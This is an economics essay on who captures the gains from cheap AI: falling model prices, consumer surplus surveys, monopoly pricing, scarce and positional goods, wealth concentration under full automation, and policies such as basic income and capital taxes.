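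*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that list prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models, every 1.6 years for mid-range models and every 3.6 years for flagships. The flagship figure is unreliable because the fitted trend explains only 3 percent of the variation. The paper also counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so the measured flagship price can't fall below that threshold. Still, a slower decline in top prices is consistent with the rising cost of running the best models.

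The last few points of ability can make an AI model much more expensive to use. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ran two Meta models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task, while Muse Ember scored 36 at 14 cents, about a fiftieth of the cost (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). A company with a million such tasks would pay almost $7 million for Wonder and $140,000 for Ember.

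Whether Wonder is worth the extra money depends on the task. The two models scored the same on a test of automating office software, but Ember has much less factual knowledge. It answered only 21 percent of factual questions correctly and declined to answer 64 percent. A buyer who needs only routine automation gains nothing by paying more for Wonder, but Ember's low price doesn't help if it can't do the task.

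Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 got the same score as Ember for 41 cents a task. Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3 scored one point more than Ember but cost $2.39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. A company that sells at Spark's level of ability therefore has to beat the price of its own supplier's newer model, which is 17 times lower. A company with a lead can charge a high price only until such a model appears.

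Competition can suddenly lower the price of a new AI ability. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and a few months later DeepSeek charged 55 cents for its comparable R1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that o1's high price reflected market power rather than cost. That is plausible but unproven, since DeepSeek may have sold R1 at little or no profit, and OpenAI's running costs may have been higher. R1 did not bring every price down, and some customers still paid a great deal for better models. In the following quarter, the paper's price for reasoning models was $10, or 23 times the price of other models.

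### Who keeps the gain

*Consumer surplus* is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. If someone would pay up to $30 for a service that costs $10, the surplus is $20. A cheaper product may increase this surplus without increasing the seller's income, and past innovations suggest that it usually does.

William Nordhaus of Yale estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations, as Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) reports. He used data on the whole American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much profits rose when productivity did. Faster productivity growth should have brought much higher profits if innovators kept the gains, but lower prices if competitors soon copied them.

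His result combines two estimates. Innovators captured about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals caught up. If savings continue forever at a steady level, a simple formula gives the innovator's share of their value today:

innovator's share = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly loss)

The *discount rate* is how much less a dollar is worth for each year of waiting. With a discount rate of 9 percent, the formula gives 7% × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or 2.2 percent. An innovation that saves the economy $100 million a year would earn its maker $7 million in the first year and a little over $2 million in the sixth, while everyone else kept the rest.

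In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the gains from their innovations. Investors who don't realize how small this share is may pay too much for innovative companies. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's earlier paper, suggests that this mistake contributed to the dot-com bubble.

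The 2.2 percent is an average over half a century, and it covers many improvements that nobody owned, such as better ways to organize a warehouse. Profit figures also miss the gains that innovators took as high salaries. More importantly for AI, the estimate depends on rivals copying quickly. If a company captured half of the gain at first and lost only 2 percent of that share each year, the formula would give it 41 percent. Nordhaus's figure describes what happens when the third premise fails, so it doesn't show that a lasting leader would earn little.

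If AI provided $10 trillion of value a year, even 2.2 percent of that would be $220 billion.

### What people would need to be paid to give up AI

The best estimate of consumer surplus from generative AI comes from an experiment. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 Americans in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for money. Each person got one random offer between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount shows how many users value a month of access at more than that.

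In March 2026, the average user needed $124.50 to give up AI for a month, up from $98 in summer 2025. Across 115 million users in the United States, that comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. The researchers compare this with the $14.2 billion that generative AI earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. On those figures, consumers received at least 92 percent of the combined surplus and revenue. Collis had calculated a similar share, 93 percent, for 2024.

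Both the surplus and the comparison are uncertain. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and the average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Half of the users would have accepted about $11 a month, and if every user valued AI at that amount, the surplus would be only about $16 billion. But 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation leaves out any value above that amount, so the true average could be higher.

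The revenue figure comes from a mid-2025 forecast and excludes sales to businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's income. The industry's sales have grown enormously since then, while the value that individual users put on AI fell slightly between March and July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. Consumers probably still get most of the value of chatbots, but less than 92 percent of it.

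The survey also helps explain why suppliers capture so little. People who used several AI tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one, and there was no clear difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The $124.50 measures the loss of every chatbot. Most users would lose far less if only one disappeared, because they could switch to another, and no company can charge its customers much more than that smaller loss.

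### Cheap units and large revenue

Revenue can rise even when prices fall. If the price of an AI task falls by 90% and customers buy 20 times as many tasks, spending on them doubles. Similarly, the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865 how more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

The AI industry has developed this way so far. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that every layer of the industry had record revenue in 2026 after years of tenfold annual price cuts. An investor's account deserves some caution, but the companies' own figures are consistent with it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose 3.5-fold in eight months, which is equivalent to 6.5-fold in a year. If all of that growth were a response to prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year, ε would be between about 1.8 and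 2.2 under the spending formula.

That is too simple to be a real estimate. Customers also spent more because models could do new kinds of work, more people had heard of them, and companies had had time to reorganize. Many customers move up to better models, and few buy the same ability every year at a tenth of the price. For the leading labs, these upgrades may matter more than cheaper access to old abilities. Part of the labs' revenue therefore depends on staying ahead, and would go to a competitor that overtook them.

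AI sales can't keep growing at this rate for long either. At 6.5-fold annual growth, they would rise from about $150 billion a year to more than the world's entire annual output in about three and a half years.

### When a producer keeps the price up

So far, the price has fallen along with the cost of production. A company without competitors can decide otherwise.

Suppose customers have a million tasks a month, and the most they would pay for a task ranges evenly from nothing to $20. A monopolist with a cost of $10 per task makes the most profit by charging $15. Its cost then falls 100-fold to 10 cents. The most profitable price falls only to $10.05:

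| | Price | Tasks sold | Monthly profit | Monthly consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, before the cost falls | $15.00 | 250,000 | $1.25 million | $0.6 million |
| Monopoly, after | $10.05 | 497,500 | $4.95 million | $2.5 million |
| Competition, after | $0.10 | 995,000 | none | $9.9 million |

The technology is the same in the last two rows. Under competition, nearly everyone with a use for the service can buy it, and the customers get the whole gain. The monopolist passes on half of the saving, and about half of the tasks go undone even though they would cost almost nothing to do.

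A monopolist has even less reason to cut its price when ε is below 1, because a lower price brings in less money while supplying the extra units costs more. The leader's share falls from half of spending to 9 percent only if competition forces the price down. Without competition, the leader would keep raising the price until customers switched to an alternative, such as human workers or an older model. If a human lawyer charges $500 for a contract and AI can draft an equally good one at a cost of $5, a company with the only such AI could charge $499. This is limit pricing, with the lawyer as the rival. The customer would save only $1, and the company would keep the rest of the gain as profit.

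Real monopolists often charge different customers different prices, which makes the outcome less stark. A company can sell a weak model cheaply to people who wouldn't pay for the strong one, and keep the strong one expensive. More people then get some AI, and the company also earns more.

Prices can also fall in a market with a dominant seller. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, even though NVIDIA has a large market share and earns a high margin. Meanwhile, many developers are competing to use better algorithms, which have been lowering the price of AI services by a factor of three a year.

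Competition among AI models has recently been intense. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1, it charged $4.25 per million output tokens, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost $25 to $50. An xAI model had been the cheapest near the frontier for only a few hours before that, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats the long fall in prices as a sign of both more competition and greater efficiency.

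Competition among AI developers makes AI cheap, but AI is only one input to most of what people buy. The final products become cheap only if the businesses that use AI also compete. If AI cuts the cost of preparing a will from $1,000 to $50 but the law lets only a few licensed firms sell wills, those firms can keep charging nearly $1,000, and little of the savings goes to their customers or the AI company.

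Goods that are cheap to make are cheap to buy only where sellers have to compete, however capable the AI is. This makes it hard for a leader in AI to collect a large rent on goods that are cheap for everyone. If rivals can match its AI, prices fall toward cost and most of the rent disappears. If they can't, the leader may keep the rent, but largely by charging far more than its goods cost to make.

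## What abundance would leave unequal

A price can be many times the cost of production and still be trivial to the buyer. In a world where nearly everyone can afford a good life, a leading company could sell each of eight billion people a year of AI services for $55. If the services cost $5 to supply, the extra $50 would leave nobody much poorer but would earn the company $400 billion a year. NVIDIA earns about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate.

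### Profits, poverty and power

A lead in AI could bring the leader outsized profits, leave others badly off, or give the leader power over them. Abundance affects each outcome differently.

The leader's profits depend on whether rivals can match its AI, and hardly at all on whether other goods are scarce. Abundance may even raise profits, because richer customers can pay more.

Of the three, abundance rules out only poverty. The abundance has to be widespread, because low prices don't help people who have no income.

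Power can survive abundance because people may depend heavily on something that costs them little. Tap water is cheap, but a company that could shut off a city's only supply would have great power over the residents. AI could be similar. American chatbot users value AI at far more than they pay for it, and would lose that extra value if their only supplier cut them off. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that leading AI companies could threaten whole countries with something like a national strike by their artificial workers. The threat is weak if a country can switch to another supplier or has already downloaded a good open-weight model.

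### Would plenty weaken the wish to win?

If both sides expect to be rich, they may compete less fiercely. That depends on how much people who already have a lot still value a bigger share.

Suppose the winner of a contest gets 90 percent of total output, Y, and the loser gets 10 percent. Economists describe the benefit a person gets from consumption, c, with a *utility function*. A common choice is the natural logarithm, ln c, under which doubling someone's income is worth the same whether the person is poor or rich. The gain from winning is then:

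ln(0.9Y) − ln(0.1Y) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Y cancels out, so the gain is the same however large output becomes. Under another common choice, −1/c, extra income matters less and less. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth ten times as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The gain from winning is then:

1/(0.1Y) − 1/(0.9Y) ≈ 8.9/Y

This shrinks toward zero as output grows. If people care only about rank, the gain never shrinks, because someone still has to come second.

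| Total output | Gain from winning under ln c | Gain under −1/c | Gain if only rank counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.089 | 1 |

(The units differ between columns, so only the changes within a column mean anything.)

Abundance therefore eases competition only if the competitors' desire for more falls quickly as they gain more. That may be true of many individuals, but it is less likely to be true of governments that fear each other, because a state's security depends on its strength relative to its rivals.

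*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) describes another way wealth could end a race. In its model, two teams race to build AGI. Faster development makes everyone richer but also increases the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The loser gets a fixed fraction of what the winner gets. Currie mostly uses logarithmic utility, so the extra consumption from winning is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. But richer people have better lives to lose, and once they are rich enough, the added danger outweighs the benefit of winning.

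In one of Currie's examples, the loser gets 30 percent less than the winner, and overtaking the leader cuts everyone's chance of survival by about 1.8 percent. The follower gives up only when the leader has pushed AI so far that consumption has grown about a million-fold, which leaves a one-in-four chance of survival. With a 90–10 split, the prize for winning would be six times as large, and the race would go on for longer. In an economic contest that puts nobody's life at risk, the follower would not have this reason to give up. Currie finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by arguing that there will be enough GDP for everyone.

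### What stays scarce

Some things remain scarce however good AI gets, and when other goods become cheap, people may spend the savings on these scarce things. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this spending raises the income of the people who own them.

Suppose an economy has $100 worth of basic resources a year. Making AI goods takes $40 of them, and people consume the other $60 directly. If people always spend as much on land as on this direct consumption, landowners collect $60 in rent. If AI improves and making all the AI goods people want takes only $10, direct consumption rises to $90, and so does rent. But if AI goods get cheaper and people buy so many more that making them takes $70, rent falls to $30. So landowners gain from automation only when total spending on automated goods falls.

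Land and other natural resources currently earn only about 5 percent of world income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, though it could approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there.

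A fixed supply of chips doesn't guarantee their owners a high income. Song compares two cases. In the first, demand for AI is limited while algorithms keep improving, so the existing chips become more than enough and the rent they earn falls almost to zero. In the second, demand always exceeds what the chips can handle, and the rent rises by about a third in the simulation. NVIDIA's profits look like the second case for now, but they could become more like the first if demand leveled off.

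When a scarce good is for sale, access to it depends on who has money and who owns the good. In Song's model, the share of land each person uses is an average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. If the two count equally, someone who owns no land but has 1 percent of the other purchasing power uses half a percent of the land. Dividing land ownership equally can make access less equal. For example, if farmers own land but have little money, an equal division would transfer some of their land to landless programmers who could already afford to rent some.

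*Positional goods* are valuable because other people don't have them. Suppose ten families want the three houses on a beach. If all ten become ten times richer, they bid up the price, and the same three families get the houses. The economist Alex Imas and his colleague Kristof Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group would be barred from buying it, according to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*. In a follow-up experiment, that premium shrank sharply when AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that AI could easily make more.

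AI could raise the value of human work that people want for its own sake. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move toward a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the person providing the service. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury. Everyone has 24 hours a day, so human attention is more evenly distributed than land, and this sector could spread income widely. But some people's attention is worth much more than others'. A famous singer with a rich audience might earn far more than a neighborhood music teacher.

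Political control is scarce in a stricter sense, because higher output doesn't create more of it. A parliament has a fixed number of seats, and if the owners of AI gain more say over the laws, other people have less.

### Wealth after full automation

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that AI could eventually make wealth increasingly concentrated even as output soars. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. As the rich bought more machines, each new one added less output, while workers became more valuable. In developed countries, capital's share of income stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

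*Full automation* would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. An extra robot would then be useful without an extra worker, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

Incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth. The usual measure is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Owning a home would help less than one might expect, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

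The gap could then keep growing. If a rich family's wealth grows by 7 percent a year and everyone else's by 5 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 37 years. Rich investors may earn higher returns because they can buy into private companies, which held 19 percent of American corporate capital at the time of the essay, up from 8 percent in 2000. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

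In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share would ever reach zero. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to grow without limit. Investors will keep adding capital only if the return compensates them for waiting, perhaps 3 percent a year, and for equipment becoming obsolete, perhaps 30 percent a year for AI hardware. Investment therefore levels off eventually, unless one more machine would still return 33 percent a year no matter how many already exist. Capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

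Albrecht is right that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. But hardware becomes obsolete because newer hardware does more for the same money, a benefit that the 33 percent figure leaves out. A capital share of 70 percent would already be about twice the historical level, enough to raise most of Trammell and Patel's concerns.

Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, questions whether any of this would be a problem. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he reasons that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He also expects people to keep wanting things made by other people, which would create work. He cites as a precedent the new kinds of work that appeared as farming jobs disappeared. *What will remain for people to do* adds two more reasons to expect some paid work. People would keep the tasks where their disadvantage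 is smallest, and there may be moral reasons to reserve some decisions for humans.

Thompson's second point is stronger than his first. Robots that could serve everyone will serve only those who can pay, unless someone decides otherwise. But a preference for human company would keep some income going to people who own nothing. The amount would depend on how much human company paying customers wanted.

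Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks the premises describe an implausible world. The premises are that humans will still own the capital and that governments will respect property rights however large the fortunes become. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. In that case, inequality among people would be a minor concern.

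This debate is about AI far more capable than a moderate lead would provide. A model 20 percent better than its rivals doesn't make human labor unnecessary. And full automation could concentrate wealth even if a hundred companies sold equally good AI, because the main divide would be between people who own capital and people who don't. A moderate lead matters here mainly because of timing. A company that earned large profits shortly before full automation could invest them in robots and data centers, and its shareholders might stay ahead long after rivals had matched its models.

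*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares partial and full automation in one model. Under partial automation, people still have to do some essential tasks. Inequality rises at first and then returns toward its earlier level, because those tasks become the bottleneck and the people who do them earn more. Under full automation, the bottleneck is physical capital such as computers and robots, whose share of income approaches 100 percent. The share going to AI software falls toward zero in both cases. The developer of the best model might therefore earn a large income for a while and then lose most of it to the owners of hardware, unless it had bought the hardware too.

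### Power over people who no longer work

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and society, argues that money will matter more after AGI, contrary to the common view that it will hardly matter. Today, equipment is much easier to buy than talent. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. If AI can do the work of the best engineers, anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of them. Wealthy people and companies would then get results more reliably, and a talented newcomer with no money would have little chance of competing with them.

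Most people would also lose their main source of bargaining power, which is that someone needs their work. Laine thinks modern states have treated their citizens well partly because educated, prosperous workers made them stronger. He worries about a society where hardly anyone can rise and the powerful have no practical reason to listen to everyone else. He is less worried about material want, since a government could pay everyone an income out of the wealth AI creates.

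Carvalho develops a similar worry into a worst case, which he calls a tail risk, where the economy becomes concentrated in a few AI companies, human skills collapse, and democratic institutions break down. Only the concentration depends on AI companies keeping a lead over their rivals.

The concentration begins when governments competing with other countries finance a few AI companies and exempt them from regulation. These companies buy up suppliers of energy and chips, then raise prices for customers who depend on them. A business that has replaced 200 accountants with AI can't quickly hire them back, so its AI supplier could charge almost as much as the accountants used to cost. With few wages left to tax, the government depends on the AI companies for revenue, which gives them influence over public spending. Carvalho accepts that cheap, widely available AI would make this much less likely,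 though the companies that sell AI applications could still become dominant.

The loss of skills would reinforce itself. A student who reads that AI outperforms 85 percent of programmers has less reason to learn programming. Fewer people then become good at it, so companies have more reason to automate and the next students have even less reason to learn.

Democratic institutions could break down even if AI models were cheap and no developer had a lead. European elites accepted democracy and welfare programs in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest would have stopped production. If robots handled production and AI helped the police, the owners of capital would have less to fear from a strike or a revolt. Carvalho concludes that these owners would then have no incentive to support a basic income for everyone else.

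Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about democracy. They argue that if hard work no longer drives the economy, governments can tax heavily without discouraging it, and voters may think inherited capital deserves less protection than earned wages. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because technology will enable many of them to cause great harm. That last idea is unconvincing, because a government that feared its citizens in this way would have a strong reason to watch and restrict them.

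How far these arguments apply to a moderate lead depends on how much work AI takes over. As long as businesses need millions of employees, those employees can strike, quit or vote with some confidence that the economy can't do without them. But control over access to AI is already a political issue, as the U.S. government showed when it intervened over Mythos Preview, a model with a lead of only months.

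### From high output to widespread abundance

High output becomes widespread abundance only if most people have a claim on some of it. The claim can come from wages, government payments or ownership. If AI pushes wages down, the other two have to make up the difference.

Growth makes paying everyone in the world an income much easier to afford. If world output rose tenfold to about $1,000 trillion, 8 percent of it would pay $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people. The same payments today would take most of what the world produces. Collecting the tax and sending the money across borders would be the hard part, since governments mostly support their own citizens.

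The simplest policy is a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues point out that the payment has to rise with the economy to limit inequality. If average income grows by 10 percent a year, a fixed payment that starts at 20 percent of average income falls to less than 8 percent after ten years. If prices are stable or falling, that payment might still buy a comfortable life, which would end poverty but wouldn't stop the rich from getting further ahead.

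*Universal basic capital* gives people shares in companies instead. The dividends grow automatically with the capital stock, but Growiec and colleagues warn that ownership will become concentrated again if people can sell their shares. Some public programs already work a little like this. City Journal cites research by Sylvain Catherine and colleagues, who count future Social Security benefits as wealth. By that measure, Social Security makes up about half the wealth of the bottom 90 percent of Americans, and the richest Americans' share of total wealth has changed little in three decades.

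These programs need funding. A tax on AI services may reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital in the short run, according to Growiec and colleagues, because ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. After full automation, income shifts to computers and robots, so a tax on AI software would raise relatively little.

Albrecht objects that workers may end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means every investment has to earn 10 percent before tax. Companies stop buying machines that earn less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, produce less and earn lower wages. This is a serious objection while most people still live on wages. It matters little once wages are a negligible part of income, though the tax would still slow growth.

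Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that investors who earn 5 percent a year and put all their new investment in a country with lower taxes need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the country they are leaving. At 100 percent a year, they need at most one year. Trammell and Patel therefore favor a tax that all countries impose together, but admit that countries would find it hard to agree on one. Carvalho describes a stranger way to avoid tax, in which a rich family could convert its car factory to make robots that grow the family's food and run its household. The government would have little to tax because there would be no sales or wages.

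Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income. Trammell and Patel conclude that such a tax wouldn't be enough to contain inequality. It could still greatly reduce poverty. In the example of a $1,000 trillion world economy, 5 percent would be more than $6,000 a year for every person.

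Competition affects how much these payments can buy, because the only company selling a medicine everyone needs can raise the price when a basic income is introduced. A government that wants widespread abundance therefore has reason to prevent monopolies even if it also redistributes income.

### Could people accept the inequality?

Mowshowitz makes a good case that people could live well even if wealth remained very unequal. He thinks how much people have in absolute terms matters most. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without aging, even if other people owned galaxies. He cites a recent review of many studies, which found that economic inequality doesn't by itself mean worse well-being or mental health. A very small tax on the rich could also give everyone material wealth beyond anything available today.

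Envy is a weak reason to object to the inequality that would remain under abundance. Thompson notes that people judge their lives by comparison and that social media has given them far richer people to compare themselves with, which may well make them unhappy. But it is hard to argue that someone with excellent health care, a good home and plenty of free time suffers a serious injustice because a stranger is much richer.

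The better reply is that people who live on payments from the owners of AI lack security, because they have plenty only while the payments continue. If they can't strike and their votes count for little, they have no way to object when the owners or the government cut the payments. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He accepts that people often have good reason to fear great wealth because it turns into power, and he describes support for people without capital or leverage as charity.

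Abundance makes unequal consumption much easier to accept but does little to justify unequal control. Two families might both live well on $100,000 a year. One receives it as a grant that a few wealthy owners can cancel, while the other receives it from shares it has a legal right to keep. The second family is safer, as long as the courts still enforce its rights against much richer people.
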